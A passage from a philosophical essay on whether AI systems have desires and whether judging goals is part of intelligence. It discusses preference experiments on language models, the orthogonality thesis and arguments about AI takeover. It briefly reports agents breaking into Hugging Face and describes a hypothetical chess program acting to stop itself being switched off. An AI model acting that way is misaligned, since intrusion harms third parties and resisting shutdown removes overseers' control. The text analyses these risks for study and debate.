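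Timothy Schroeder proposed a *learning theory* of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). Brains contain a mechanism that strengthens whatever habits and connections were active just before a certain internal signal, which Schroeder links to dopamine release in people. On this theory, a mother wants her daughter to be well if the thought or sight of her daughter being well tends to set off that signal. Action and pleasure are only the usual effects of a desire, so a patient such as LD, who started almost nothing unprompted, could still have desires.

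The table applies the theories to Deep Blue, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, and a language-model agent (a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running programs).

| Theory | Deep Blue | CoinRun agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Wants to win: it changes its moves to suit its opponent's | Wants to move right: it gets past obstacles to do so | Wants to finish its task, at least while it is working on it |
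| Pleasure | No: nothing suggests that it feels anything | No: its reward is a number, and nothing suggests that it feels good | Unknown: it may say it is pleased, but it learned from text in which people say so |
| Good-based | Only if a high score for a position counts as seeing it as good | Doubtful: it has an estimate of future reward and no idea of what is good | The best candidate: it ranks outcomes and gives reasons |
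| Learning | No: it does not learn from a win while it plays | Perhaps during training, if the source of the reward counts as part of the agent | Perhaps during training, but usually not in use, when its settings no longer change |

Only the disposition theory clearly implies that machines want what they achieve, and it implies this for all three. A sceptic will conclude that the theory is too permissive, since it also implies that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. A defender can accept that a thermostat has one very simple want. They agree about what the thermostat does, so part of their dispute is over how to use the word "want". Under the pleasure theory, whether a language model wants anything depends instead on whether it feels anything, which is a question of fact that nobody knows how to settle.

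### Trained by reward

It is tempting to think that a system trained by reward must want reward. A very small program shows why this doesn't follow. Its whole policy is one number, θ, which starts at 0. In each round it presses button A with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

and otherwise presses B, so at first it is equally likely to press either. Whenever it presses A and receives a reward *r*, the training procedure adds *r*(1 − *p*) to θ. If A pays 1 and the program presses it, θ rises to 0.5 and *p* to 0.62. After a second press of A, θ is about 0.88 and *p* is 0.71.

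The program never receives the reward as input. Reward appears only in the rule that the training procedure uses to change θ. If training ends there, the program has no way to look for reward elsewhere. It will keep pressing A about seven times in ten, even if somebody moves the reward to B.

Unlike the two-button program, a dog that works for biscuits can see and smell them, and will look for one behind the sofa. Some programs are more like the dog. AIXI predicts how much reward each action will bring and chooses accordingly, so on the disposition theory it wants reward. But training by reward doesn't always produce a system that wants reward. The system may instead pursue what its designers were rewarding or, like the agent in CoinRun, something that merely coincided with it during training.

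The learning theory seems to connect reward and desire more closely, but it doesn't imply that the system wants reward either. On Schroeder's account, a person wants whatever sets off the reward signal, such as her daughter's being well, and not the signal itself. The signal must also come from the system's own representation of that thing. In CoinRun, the game checks whether the agent has touched the coin and, if so, sends it a reward of 10. If we count that check as part of the agent, perhaps the agent wanted the coin throughout its training; otherwise, on this theory, it wanted nothing. The disposition theory implies that the same agent wanted to move right.

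### Acting for reasons

The best case for taking machine goals seriously starts from agency, the capacity to act, rather than pleasure. The philosopher Patrick Butlin makes this case in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) and related work. He compares learning from reward with *supervised learning*, in which a program receives the right answer for each example. When a program learns to label photographs this way, its answers don't affect which photograph comes next. A program that learns from reward in a maze has to learn how each move affects what it will meet later. We can therefore explain its moves by what they lead to, and Butlin thinks this is enough for a minimal kind of agency.

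Butlin makes a stronger claim about systems that use a model of their surroundings to predict the results of several actions before choosing one. These systems act because of the results they predict, and he thinks we may reasonably call this acting for a reason.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung treats agency as a profile rather than a yes-or-no question. He rates systems on how far they direct their behaviour at goals, how autonomous they are, how directly they affect the world, how far ahead they plan and whether they act for reasons. A language model that runs programs on a company's computers affects the world more directly than the same model in a chat window, even though its settings are identical. Dung can describe this difference without deciding at what point the model becomes an agent.

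Sceptics can accept most of this and still deny that it has anything to do with caring. They can argue that the goal is the designer's, because the designer chose the reward. Butlin's side can answer that evolution shaped what people find rewarding, and nobody concludes that hunger belongs to evolution. Enactivists have a better objection. If someone reversed the sign of every reward in the maze program, it would learn the opposite route and be no worse off. If someone rewired a rat to seek out poison and avoid food, it would die. The rat's rewards are connected to what keeps it alive, whereas the program's rewards could be set to any number without harming it.

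This reply shows an important difference between a program and a rat, but it doesn't undermine Butlin's main point. The program in the maze still takes a particular turn because of where the turn leads, even though it has nothing to gain or lose by getting there.

### Five hundred outcomes

Language models complicate the dispute because people can ask a model what it wants. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the answers can no longer be dismissed as repetition of the training text, because they are too consistent with one another.

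They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ran from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The model had to name the state of the world it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues put each pair in both orders, to allow for a habit of choosing whatever comes first. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ and a variance σ², choosing the values that best fitted the answers, so that

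*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time.

Choices fit this formula badly if they form a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a parrot, a parrot to a horse and a horse to a kayak. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. The formula also predicted new choices better as models grew larger. When asked an open-ended question, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

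Some of the rankings were unpleasant. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in these models.

The result bears most directly on the good-based theory. If seeing one outcome as better than another means consistently ranking it higher, then large models do something like it. But a consistent ranking can exist without a desire. A film critic's longtime assistant may be able to rank a thousand films by the critic's taste, rarely contradicting herself, without liking any of them. For the disposition theory, the choices are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that prefers saving a child to saving its own stored weights has only typed a letter and has not acted to save anyone.

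### Changing the question

A real preference should not depend on whether the options are called A and B or Red and Blue. To test this in GPT-4o and its smaller version, Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and buried them in long software logs. The models' rankings stayed strongly correlated across these changes, unlike the random rankings used as a baseline.

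Other researchers have found less stability. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, studied choices with no right answer, such as a name for a child. The models had strong and reproducible preferences, but seemingly unimportant changes to the question could change them radically. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' apparent cultural values varied greatly with the format and phrasing of the prompt, as cited in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films.

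These findings can all be true. A ranking of 500 outcomes can keep its general order, with asteroids near the bottom and cures near the top, even if many choices between closely ranked outcomes reverse. Presenting every pair in both orders also hides one kind of instability, because a model that always picks the first option will appear indifferent even though it gave opposite answers to the same question.

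If a model's choices change when a question is reworded, that doesn't by itself show that the model has no desires. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares what models say they prefer with what they choose in particular situations, and one of its rewordings changes "100 individuals are saved" to "200 individuals die". Psychologists have known for decades that people also choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths, and nobody infers from this that those people don't want to save lives.

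Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test that changes the options instead of the wording. Someone who prefers a flat with a sea view to a car should still prefer the flat if it also has a garden. Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and kept the 100 ladders whose order was clear. They had models choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a given ladder and outcome if it chose each version at least as often as every worse one.

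Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent. The same models picked the better of two versions from one ladder 97.3 per cent of the time when they saw the two side by side, so they could tell which was better. Larger models did not always do better, but reasoning before the answer helped:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
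| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The test is strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, and most of the models' choices did roughly follow the order of the ladder. But a model that chooses all seven versions equally often also passes, since the rule forbids only a fall. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices hardly varied between the worst version and the best. With reasoning on, they showed a statistically reliable rise in only 58 per cent of cases, the lowest figure for any set-up. Some of its lead may therefore come from its choices depending little on what the ladders changed.

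For the good-based theory, this weakens Mazeika and colleagues' case but doesn't remove it. The models respond to what makes an outcome better, but less steadily than a single fixed ranking would require. They were steadiest about life and species, and among the least steady about religion and personal freedom, where people disagree most. That pattern would be natural if the models had absorbed several people's values rather than formed one set of their own.

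### Four rooms and some coins

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested models' preferences through their actions as well as their stated choices. They first asked each of three Claude models what it would like to talk about, using three prompts 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned AI and creativity. Each model then explored four virtual rooms, each holding 20 letters that it could read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics. The other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The rooms changed places between sessions.

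Each model had ten sessions under each of three conditions, for a total of 90. In the first condition, the model moved about freely. In the second, it had 200 coins, and entering its favourite room cost 20 while entering the room with the criticism cost 2. In the third, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the room with the criticism earned 20. The table shows the share of the letters each model read that came from its favourite room. In the free condition, a model with no preference would read about 25 per cent of its letters there.

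| Model | Free | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 19% |

These results are evidence about the disposition theory. When nothing else was at stake, the stated preferences of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 predicted where they went. Opus 4 still read more letters in its favourite room than in any other when that room was the most expensive or paid the least, while Sonnet 4 pursued the coins instead. Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference for its favourite topics but pursued coins persistently, collecting an average of 1,150 in ten minutes, largely by going in and out of the room that paid most.

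The coins are also the weakest part of the experiment. They bought nothing except entry to rooms, and the models received no reason to save or spend them. One payment of 20 coins gave access to all the letters in the favourite room, so the higher price was a small sacrifice for a model with 200 coins. Sonnet 4 did not understand that it could stay in a room after paying once, which may explain some of its apparent change in preference.

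In a further experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave the Claude models and an open-source model a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure wellbeing, with possible scores from 42 to 294. Each model answered fairly consistently within any one version of the prompt, but trivial additions to the prompt changed its score. Asking Opus 4 to put its reply in a block of computer code raised its score from 178 to 204, and telling Sonnet 4 to assume that it disliked cats raised its score from 170 to 198.

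The questionnaire covers autonomy and purpose more than pleasure, but the result matters for the pleasure theory because reports are the most obvious evidence of what a model feels. If a report that life is going well depends on formatting, it is weak evidence of whether anything pleases the model. Denials are no better as evidence, because a model that earns reward for denying that it has feelings will deny them whether it has any or not. Tagliabue and Dung found that most of the other models they tried refused to answer 80 to 100 per cent of the time, and they attribute this to training. They also accept that, on more demanding views of what a preference is, their results are not strong evidence that the models have any.

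### Working for a cause

If a model wanted an outcome the way people usually want things, one might expect it to work harder when the outcome depended on its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

They first repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues and found equally orderly rankings, which predicted 94 per cent of new choices. Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's entry won, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from a terminal illness. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models judged the entries in pairs without knowing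 which outcome was attached to each.

The judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (margin of error 48.7 to 53.6), which was no better than chance. The same was true in each of the 28 combinations of model and task. Neither widening the gap between the two outcomes nor letting the models reason before they wrote an essay raised the rate above chance.

Other changes to the prompt did affect the work:

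| What the prompt added | Compared with | How often its work won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high | One it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to make a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" as a description of the writer | "Skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize | No prize | 40.5% |

These comparisons rule out the simple explanations that the models could not do better work, that the judges could not recognise it, or that the models ignored the prize altogether. The models did better work when asked to, and the judges recognised it, while a harmful cause made the work worse. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings do not reveal desires that motivate the models the way similar preferences might motivate an animal.

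On the disposition theory, this is good evidence that the models did not want the outcomes they ranked highly, at least not enough to write better for them. But a model might have wanted an outcome without believing in the sponsor, and by Stalnaker's definition a desire leads to action only through belief. Real desires can also leave performance unchanged. In Bates and Gignac's experiments, people presumably wanted the money, yet payment raised their intelligence test scores very little. That comparison is limited, because extra effort may not help much on an intelligence test, whereas the plea for effort clearly improved the models' writing.

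Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Perhaps preferences influence what a model recommends when asked for a recommendation, but little else. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the newest models because of the cost, so the gap between preferences and behavior may differ in some of them.

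### Pursuit without caring

Boden thought that robots would not take over society, because computers have no needs and no feelings. They "certainly won't want to", she wrote in the line that The New York Times quotes. Conscious Entities suggests that she may not take the possibility seriously enough. If her reasons are good, they show that computers want nothing in the sense of the pleasure theory, or in any sense that requires a stake in the result. But they don't rule out wants in the sense of the disposition theory, and a takeover would require only those. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 without any need to win and, as far as anyone can tell, without enjoying it.

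We can usually infer that people who don't care about a goal won't act on it, because caring supplies much of their persistence. In a program, an instruction to repeat until the tests pass can supply that persistence instead. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to deal with the same intrusion whether or not any of the agents cared about what they were doing. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, likewise requires only that a goal direct what a system does, not that the system care about it.

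Predicting what a model will do from its stated preferences would be just as wrong. GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country is a good reason not to let it allocate medical aid, where ranking is the task. But given what Zhou and Ackerman found, there is little reason to expect that GPT-4o would sabotage a translation for an American client because of that ranking.

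## Whether choosing goals is part of intelligence

A translator's problem starts after the client has decided what to have translated. If all problem-solving starts after someone has chosen a goal, then step (1), which defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems, may leave out the ability to choose goals. A chemist who spends thirty years finding brilliant answers to a question that interests no one, including herself, seems to have made a mistake, but it is unclear whether she lacked intelligence or something else.

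### Reason and the passions

On the Scottish philosopher David Hume's view, step (1) leaves nothing out. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires, aversions and other feelings that move people to act. Reason can find out what is true and what leads to what, but it cannot give anyone an aim by itself. Hume did allow that reason can correct a passion that rests on a mistake. If Bill wants to catch the number 14 bus because he wrongly thinks it goes to his grandmother's house, a timetable can change his mind about the bus, but it can't show him that he is wrong to want to see her.

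Catching the bus is an *instrumental goal*, or subgoal, because Bill pursues it as a means to something else. Seeing his grandmother is a *final goal* if he wants it for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses this distinction to state the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate ever more digits of π, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

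Bostrom notes that a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A system may also count as having a goal only if the goal affects its decisions, which takes some processing power. An intelligent system that urgently wanted to be unintelligent, and could change itself, might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is logically possible, and Bostrom does not claim that it would be easy to give a machine any particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that moving from this possibility to stronger claims exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

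If Hume is right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, a machine could not acquire a new final goal just by learning facts, which would support Bostrom's thesis. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs.

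### What follows from the definition

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Much of his thesis follows from this definition. Suppose a program looks for ways to measure out water with the two jugs. Someone types in a goal, and the program tries sequences of actions until one works. The same search works equally well for all 65,535 goals, including silly ones. If intelligence is skill of this kind, choosing a poor final goal does not make an agent less intelligent, because the skill is used only after the goal is chosen.

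The definition also lets Bostrom set aside an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except that he doesn't care about any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still plan superbly and so be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom similarly says that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand them.

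Bostrom's definition implies that judging final goals is not part of intelligence, but it doesn't imply that a mind could become extremely good at prediction and planning while its final goals stayed the same. In the same way, a definition of height that doesn't mention weight doesn't show that a man two metres tall could weigh twenty kilos. Whether a mind's goals could stay the same depends on how the mind works. In the program for the jugs, the goal and the search are separate pieces of code, so one can change without the other. They are harder to separate in a person. A student who takes up medicine to get rich may come to care about patients because of what she learns on the wards.

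### The foot soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense. They object to its use in a well-known argument about the dangers of AI:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- So superintelligent AI poses a risk of human extinction.

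The claim about control concerns *general* intelligence, since a superintelligent machine is one that far surpasses people in virtually every field that interests people. The claim about goals concerns *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon think that each claim is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but that the conclusion follows only if both claims use the word in the same sense.

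The claim about goals is doubtful if both claims concern general intelligence, because people can think about and revise their goals. A woman whose parents raised her to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing. A machine that surpassed people at nearly everything should be able to evaluate its own goals in the same way.

If both claims concern instrumental intelligence, the claim about control becomes doubtful. A chess program that models only the board is no danger to anyone. In the usual stories, it becomes dangerous when it considers the world beyond the board, works out that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and acts to prevent this. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason this broadly would not also consider whether winning matters.

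They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may see that she should lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the game should be fun for both of them, and let the child win.

In both examples, people question a goal in light of another goal they already have. The general gives up the battle to win the war, without asking whether the war is worth winning. The adult gives up the game for the sake of a pleasant afternoon. Bostrom can accept this, since he expects intelligent machines to change their subgoals routinely as they learn more. To show that intelligence includes more than he allows, Müller and Cannon need a case in which someone judges a final goal.

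### Paperclips and ecosystems

Müller and Cannon anticipate the reply that nobody can judge a final goal, because comparing two final goals would require a further goal to judge them by. They answer that anyone who relies on this reply should say so openly and defend it. Häggström (2021) attempts that defense in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

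Häggström imagines a machine that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Because it has not changed its goal yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. It should usually keep its goal, because a machine that goes on wanting paperclips will probably make more of them. Häggström concludes that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goals and change them, but would rarely have a reason to.

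He describes one exception. A more powerful machine threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other machine will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Bostrom gives a friendlier example, in which a machine makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals. In both cases the machine uses its old goal to decide whether to adopt the new one.

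The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. This answer makes his claim hard to test, because whenever a machine gives up a final goal, an observer can say that its real goal was broader, much as one could say that the toadstool's goal is to sit where it sits.

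Häggström admits his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind. He says the assumption would fail if all three of these were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out.

His argument also depends on the machine having only one final goal, whereas most people seem to have several. Suppose a man cares about his family, his reputation and gambling, each for its own sake. When he sees that gambling is harming the other two, he decides to give it up, and after some years he no longer wants to gamble. He has judged one final goal by his other final goals, without using a higher one. Häggström suggests that people are flexible about their goals partly because they do not know what their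 final goals are. On that view, the man may have discovered that he never really cared about gambling for its own sake. But he may instead have cared about it for its own sake and then stopped.

A person with several final goals can criticise each one by the others, but he can't criticise them all at once this way, because he would have no goal left to judge them by. The reply to Müller and Cannon therefore holds for a machine with a single final goal and for anyone's final goals taken together, but not for each of a person's several goals.

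### An answer key for goals

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) question the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. They call this view the *instrumentality thesis* and attribute it to Legg and Hutter as well as Bostrom. As an alternative, they suggest that the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. A machine with this ability could judge for itself the goals people gave it, and could object to them.

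Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no neutral fact decides between the two definitions, because intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is also a thick concept, since calling a person healthy describes her body and implies that its condition is good. In their view, the choice of definition depends partly on whether we want machines that are completely subservient or machines that help people decide what to aim for.

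This choice matters for what people build, but it does not settle what intelligence is. Someone can want honest machines without counting honesty as part of intelligence. Ordinary speech is better evidence for the broader definition, because people call it stupid to ruin one's health for a bet. Hume could reply that it is stupid because the gambler cares more about his health than about the bet.

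Testing how well people judge goals requires a standard for which goals are worth pursuing. Suppose an examiner lists several goals, such as counting sand, learning the cello and doubling an already large fortune, and asks which are worth a lifetime's work. A monk and a banker would probably write different answer keys, so the same candidate would get different scores. If some goals are worth pursuing whatever anyone wants, one key could be correct. If not, a candidate's intelligence depends on the values of whoever wrote the key, so intelligence is still relative to what someone wants, even when it includes judging goals.

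The monk and the banker would still both mark a candidate down for choosing a goal that is impossible to reach, rests on a false belief, or would ruin everything else she cares about. But Bostrom could also count these choices as failures of intelligence, because prediction and planning are enough to avoid them.

### Twenty-seven objects on two tables

People may differ in how well they find problems even if nobody can write a complete answer key. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, writes that solving problems is a different skill from finding, setting or defining the ones worth solving. Psychologists call the second skill *problem finding*. Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi carried out the best-known study of it, which they described in *The Creative Vision* (1976).

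They showed 31 art students two tables with 27 objects on them, and asked each student to choose some, arrange them and draw the result. They recorded how many objects each student handled, how closely he explored them and how unusual his choices were. They also recorded how late the final composition took shape and whether he changed it as he drew. A student scored high on problem finding if he handled many objects, chose some that hardly anyone else used and kept rearranging them.

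Artists and critics then rated the drawings and tended to find those by students who had scored high on problem finding more original. About seven years later, Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi found out how the students had fared as artists. Many had given up art. Those with high problem-finding scores tended to have done better, though the relation was moderate and the group was small.

The study suggests that a test with only set questions may miss something that matters in creative work. But the study also relied on goals set by other people. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi had asked for a still life, the judges decided what was original, and the art world decided who succeeded. A student who examined all 27 objects and decided that none was worth drawing would have had no drawing for the judges to rate.

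### Programs that change their goals

Programs can also form goals. In *goal reasoning*, a branch of automated planning, researchers study programs that adopt, change and drop goals while they act. Cox's mine-clearing vehicle was one of them. Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues (2022), in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, set out a simple notation for such programs. Their example is an adventure game in which a character asks the player to fetch something. An ordinary planning program can work out how to fetch the object once that is its goal, but it has no way to adopt the goal. They therefore add a function β:

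β(*g*, *r*, *s*) = *g*′

Here *g* is the present goal, *r* is a rule for changing goals, *s* is the current state and *g*′ is the new goal. When the player and the character are in the same place, a rule for errands can change the goal to getting the object to the character. If *g* is empty, the program forms a goal where it had none.

Cardona-Rivera and colleagues suggest that all programs of this kind have certain conditions to maintain, and that a program needs to check whether to adopt a new goal only when one of these conditions fails. Suppose a program has to keep the soil in a greenhouse moist. When a pipe bursts, it may drop the goal of filling the tank and adopt the goal of closing a valve. The person who wrote the condition about moist soil set the standard that both goals serve. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues also report an objection by Paredes and Ruml, who argue that such programs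 are only planning at several levels of abstraction and that researchers don't need a separate idea of goal reasoning. The greenhouse program fits that description, since both goals are means to keeping the soil moist.

*Curiosity-driven learning* needs no list of conditions. In a design that Deepak Pathak and colleagues published in 2017, a program predicts what it will observe after each action and gets a larger reward the worse its prediction is. It therefore seeks out situations it cannot yet predict, and seeks them less as its predictions improve. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this kind of learning in 54 simulated environments. In the video game Super Mario Bros., their program discovered 11 levels without any reward for making progress. One likely reason is that dying returns the program to scenes it has already seen, where it earns less reward because it can predict them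 better.

Burda and colleagues also put a television in a maze and let the program change the channel. The program kept earning reward from the unpredictable pictures, and it took much longer to learn its way through the maze. Nobody had told the program to pursue the next level or the television, but its designers had decided that surprise should earn reward. They regarded the television as a distraction because they wanted the program to explore the maze.

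Other programs generate their own explicit tasks. Voyager, a 2023 program that plays the video game Minecraft, uses a language model to propose its next task based on the items it has and what it can already do. Its designers instructed the model to aim to discover as many different things as possible.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues went further by training a language model on programming puzzles that it invented itself. The model tries to solve each puzzle, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. The reward for inventing a puzzle is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, but a puzzle the model never solves earns nothing. A puzzle it solves in one of eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, and one it solves in six of eight earns 0.25. Zhao and colleagues report that their model did better on coding and mathematics tests than comparable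 models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected.

Although no person chose the individual puzzles in this experiment, the designers chose the rule that a good puzzle is hard but not impossible, and they judged the model by tests that other people had written. Models that played ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 depended more directly on other people's goals, because each game's designer had already decided what counted as winning.

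In all these cases, a program can choose many of its goals, but a designer set the standard by which it chooses them. Something similar is true of people. Evolution presumably made children curious, yet we still say that a child chose to take the clock apart.

### Thirty-nine runs out of forty

An older experiment seems to do without a goal altogether. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described simulated robots that had to get through a maze. A program produced many controllers for the robots, kept the better ones and varied them to produce the next generation. Usually, a controller counts as better if its robot ends up closer to the exit. In a maze with dead ends near the exit, this favours robots that drive into a dead end and stay there.

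Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, favoured robots that ended up far from where earlier robots had ended up, regardless of how close they were to the exit. Once many robots had reached a dead end, the method no longer favoured robots that went there, so the search spread to other parts of the maze. In a hard maze, the usual method produced a robot that reached the exit in 3 runs out of 40, while novelty search did so in 39.

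The experiment shows that rewarding progress towards a goal can be a poor way to reach it. But it does not show how to judge success without a goal, since Lehman and Stanley counted a run as solved only if a robot reached the exit. They also decided that two robots differed if they stopped in different places. If they had compared robots by how often they turned, they might have produced many robots that spun differently but never left the start. And when they opened the maze's outer wall, novelty search seldom solved the maze, because the robots could keep finding new places outside it.

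### Adapting with too little knowledge

A definition might avoid goals by describing how an intelligent system works instead of what it achieves. Wang proposes such a definition in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks definitions like Minsky's give researchers no good way to say which problems require intelligence. If researchers choose the problems that only people can solve, a problem stops requiring intelligence as soon as a computer solves it.

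Wang instead defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited memory and speed, must handle new tasks whenever they arrive, and cannot restrict what those tasks are about. It uses its past experience to do the best it can. Wang considers a fixed ability, however useful, the opposite of intelligence. By this definition, a pocket calculator is not intelligent, because it follows a procedure its makers settled beforehand, and neither is Block's conversation machine, because its table of replies never changes.

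Wang also says that adapting is an attempt and doesn't require success. Suppose a courier learns that the ring road is quickest on weekday mornings, and takes it on a morning when an accident has blocked it. She arrives later than she would have if she had learned nothing, but she has still adapted, because her choice made sense given her experience. Wang's definition therefore doesn't measure intelligence by how often someone reaches a goal.

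The word "insufficient" still implies a goal. The courier's knowledge of the streets may be insufficient for delivering a parcel by noon but sufficient for delivering it by Friday. Wang writes that knowledge and resources are insufficient with respect to the problems a system must deal with, and he calls intelligence a "methodology of problem-solving".

The word "adapt" raises the same difficulty. The perverse learner with the two buttons used its experience just as the ordinary learner did, so whether it adapted well or badly depends on what it was supposed to do. Without a task, it would be hard to distinguish adapting from merely changing, since a hinge that has rusted in the rain also behaves differently because of its past.

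But the goal in Wang's definition need not be one that the system wants, because he allows tasks to come from outside the system as well as from its own reasoning. His definition therefore depends on the relativity claim but not the ownership claim. Wang also uses goals to say when a system lacks knowledge and what it is trying to do about it, whereas Legg and Hutter use them to count successes.

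### Solutions that come before their problems

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, reject given goals more thoroughly. They argue that defining a goal already defines a problem, and that general intelligence starts earlier, when problems first take shape. A universal goal would not help, because whatever an agent did to serve one part of it would harm another. The twin environments with reversed rewards had a similar effect on an agent's score.

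Weinbaum and Veitas therefore define intelligence as a process rather than an ability, one in which an agent, its surroundings and its goals gradually become distinct. They take the idea from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who called the formation of distinct things *individuation*. Their main example is evolution. A bird's wing solves the problem of flying, but nobody posed this problem before there were wings. An observer can identify the problem only by looking at the solution.

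Minsky refused to call evolution intelligent because it is so slow. A more serious objection is that we can too easily work backwards from a result to a problem it solves. A landslide, for example, solves the problem of an unstable slope. Weinbaum and Veitas accept something close to this, since they attribute a limited kind of intelligence to rivers, stars and weather systems, but calling something intelligent then tells us very little about it.

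One could exclude the landslide by saying that only the wing helps something survive. This brings back a standard, though it is a need rather than a desire. Bruiger defines biological intelligence this way, as the ability to survive. He admits that every living thing then counts as successful by definition, which leaves no way to say that a living crow is more intelligent than a living oyster.

Weinbaum and Veitas write that they "do not depart in any radical sense" from the idea of intelligence as a general capacity to solve problems. In their example of two people arguing, each person's desire to keep her convictions and persuade the other drives the exchange. But they add that the outcome may not match any goal either person had when the argument began.

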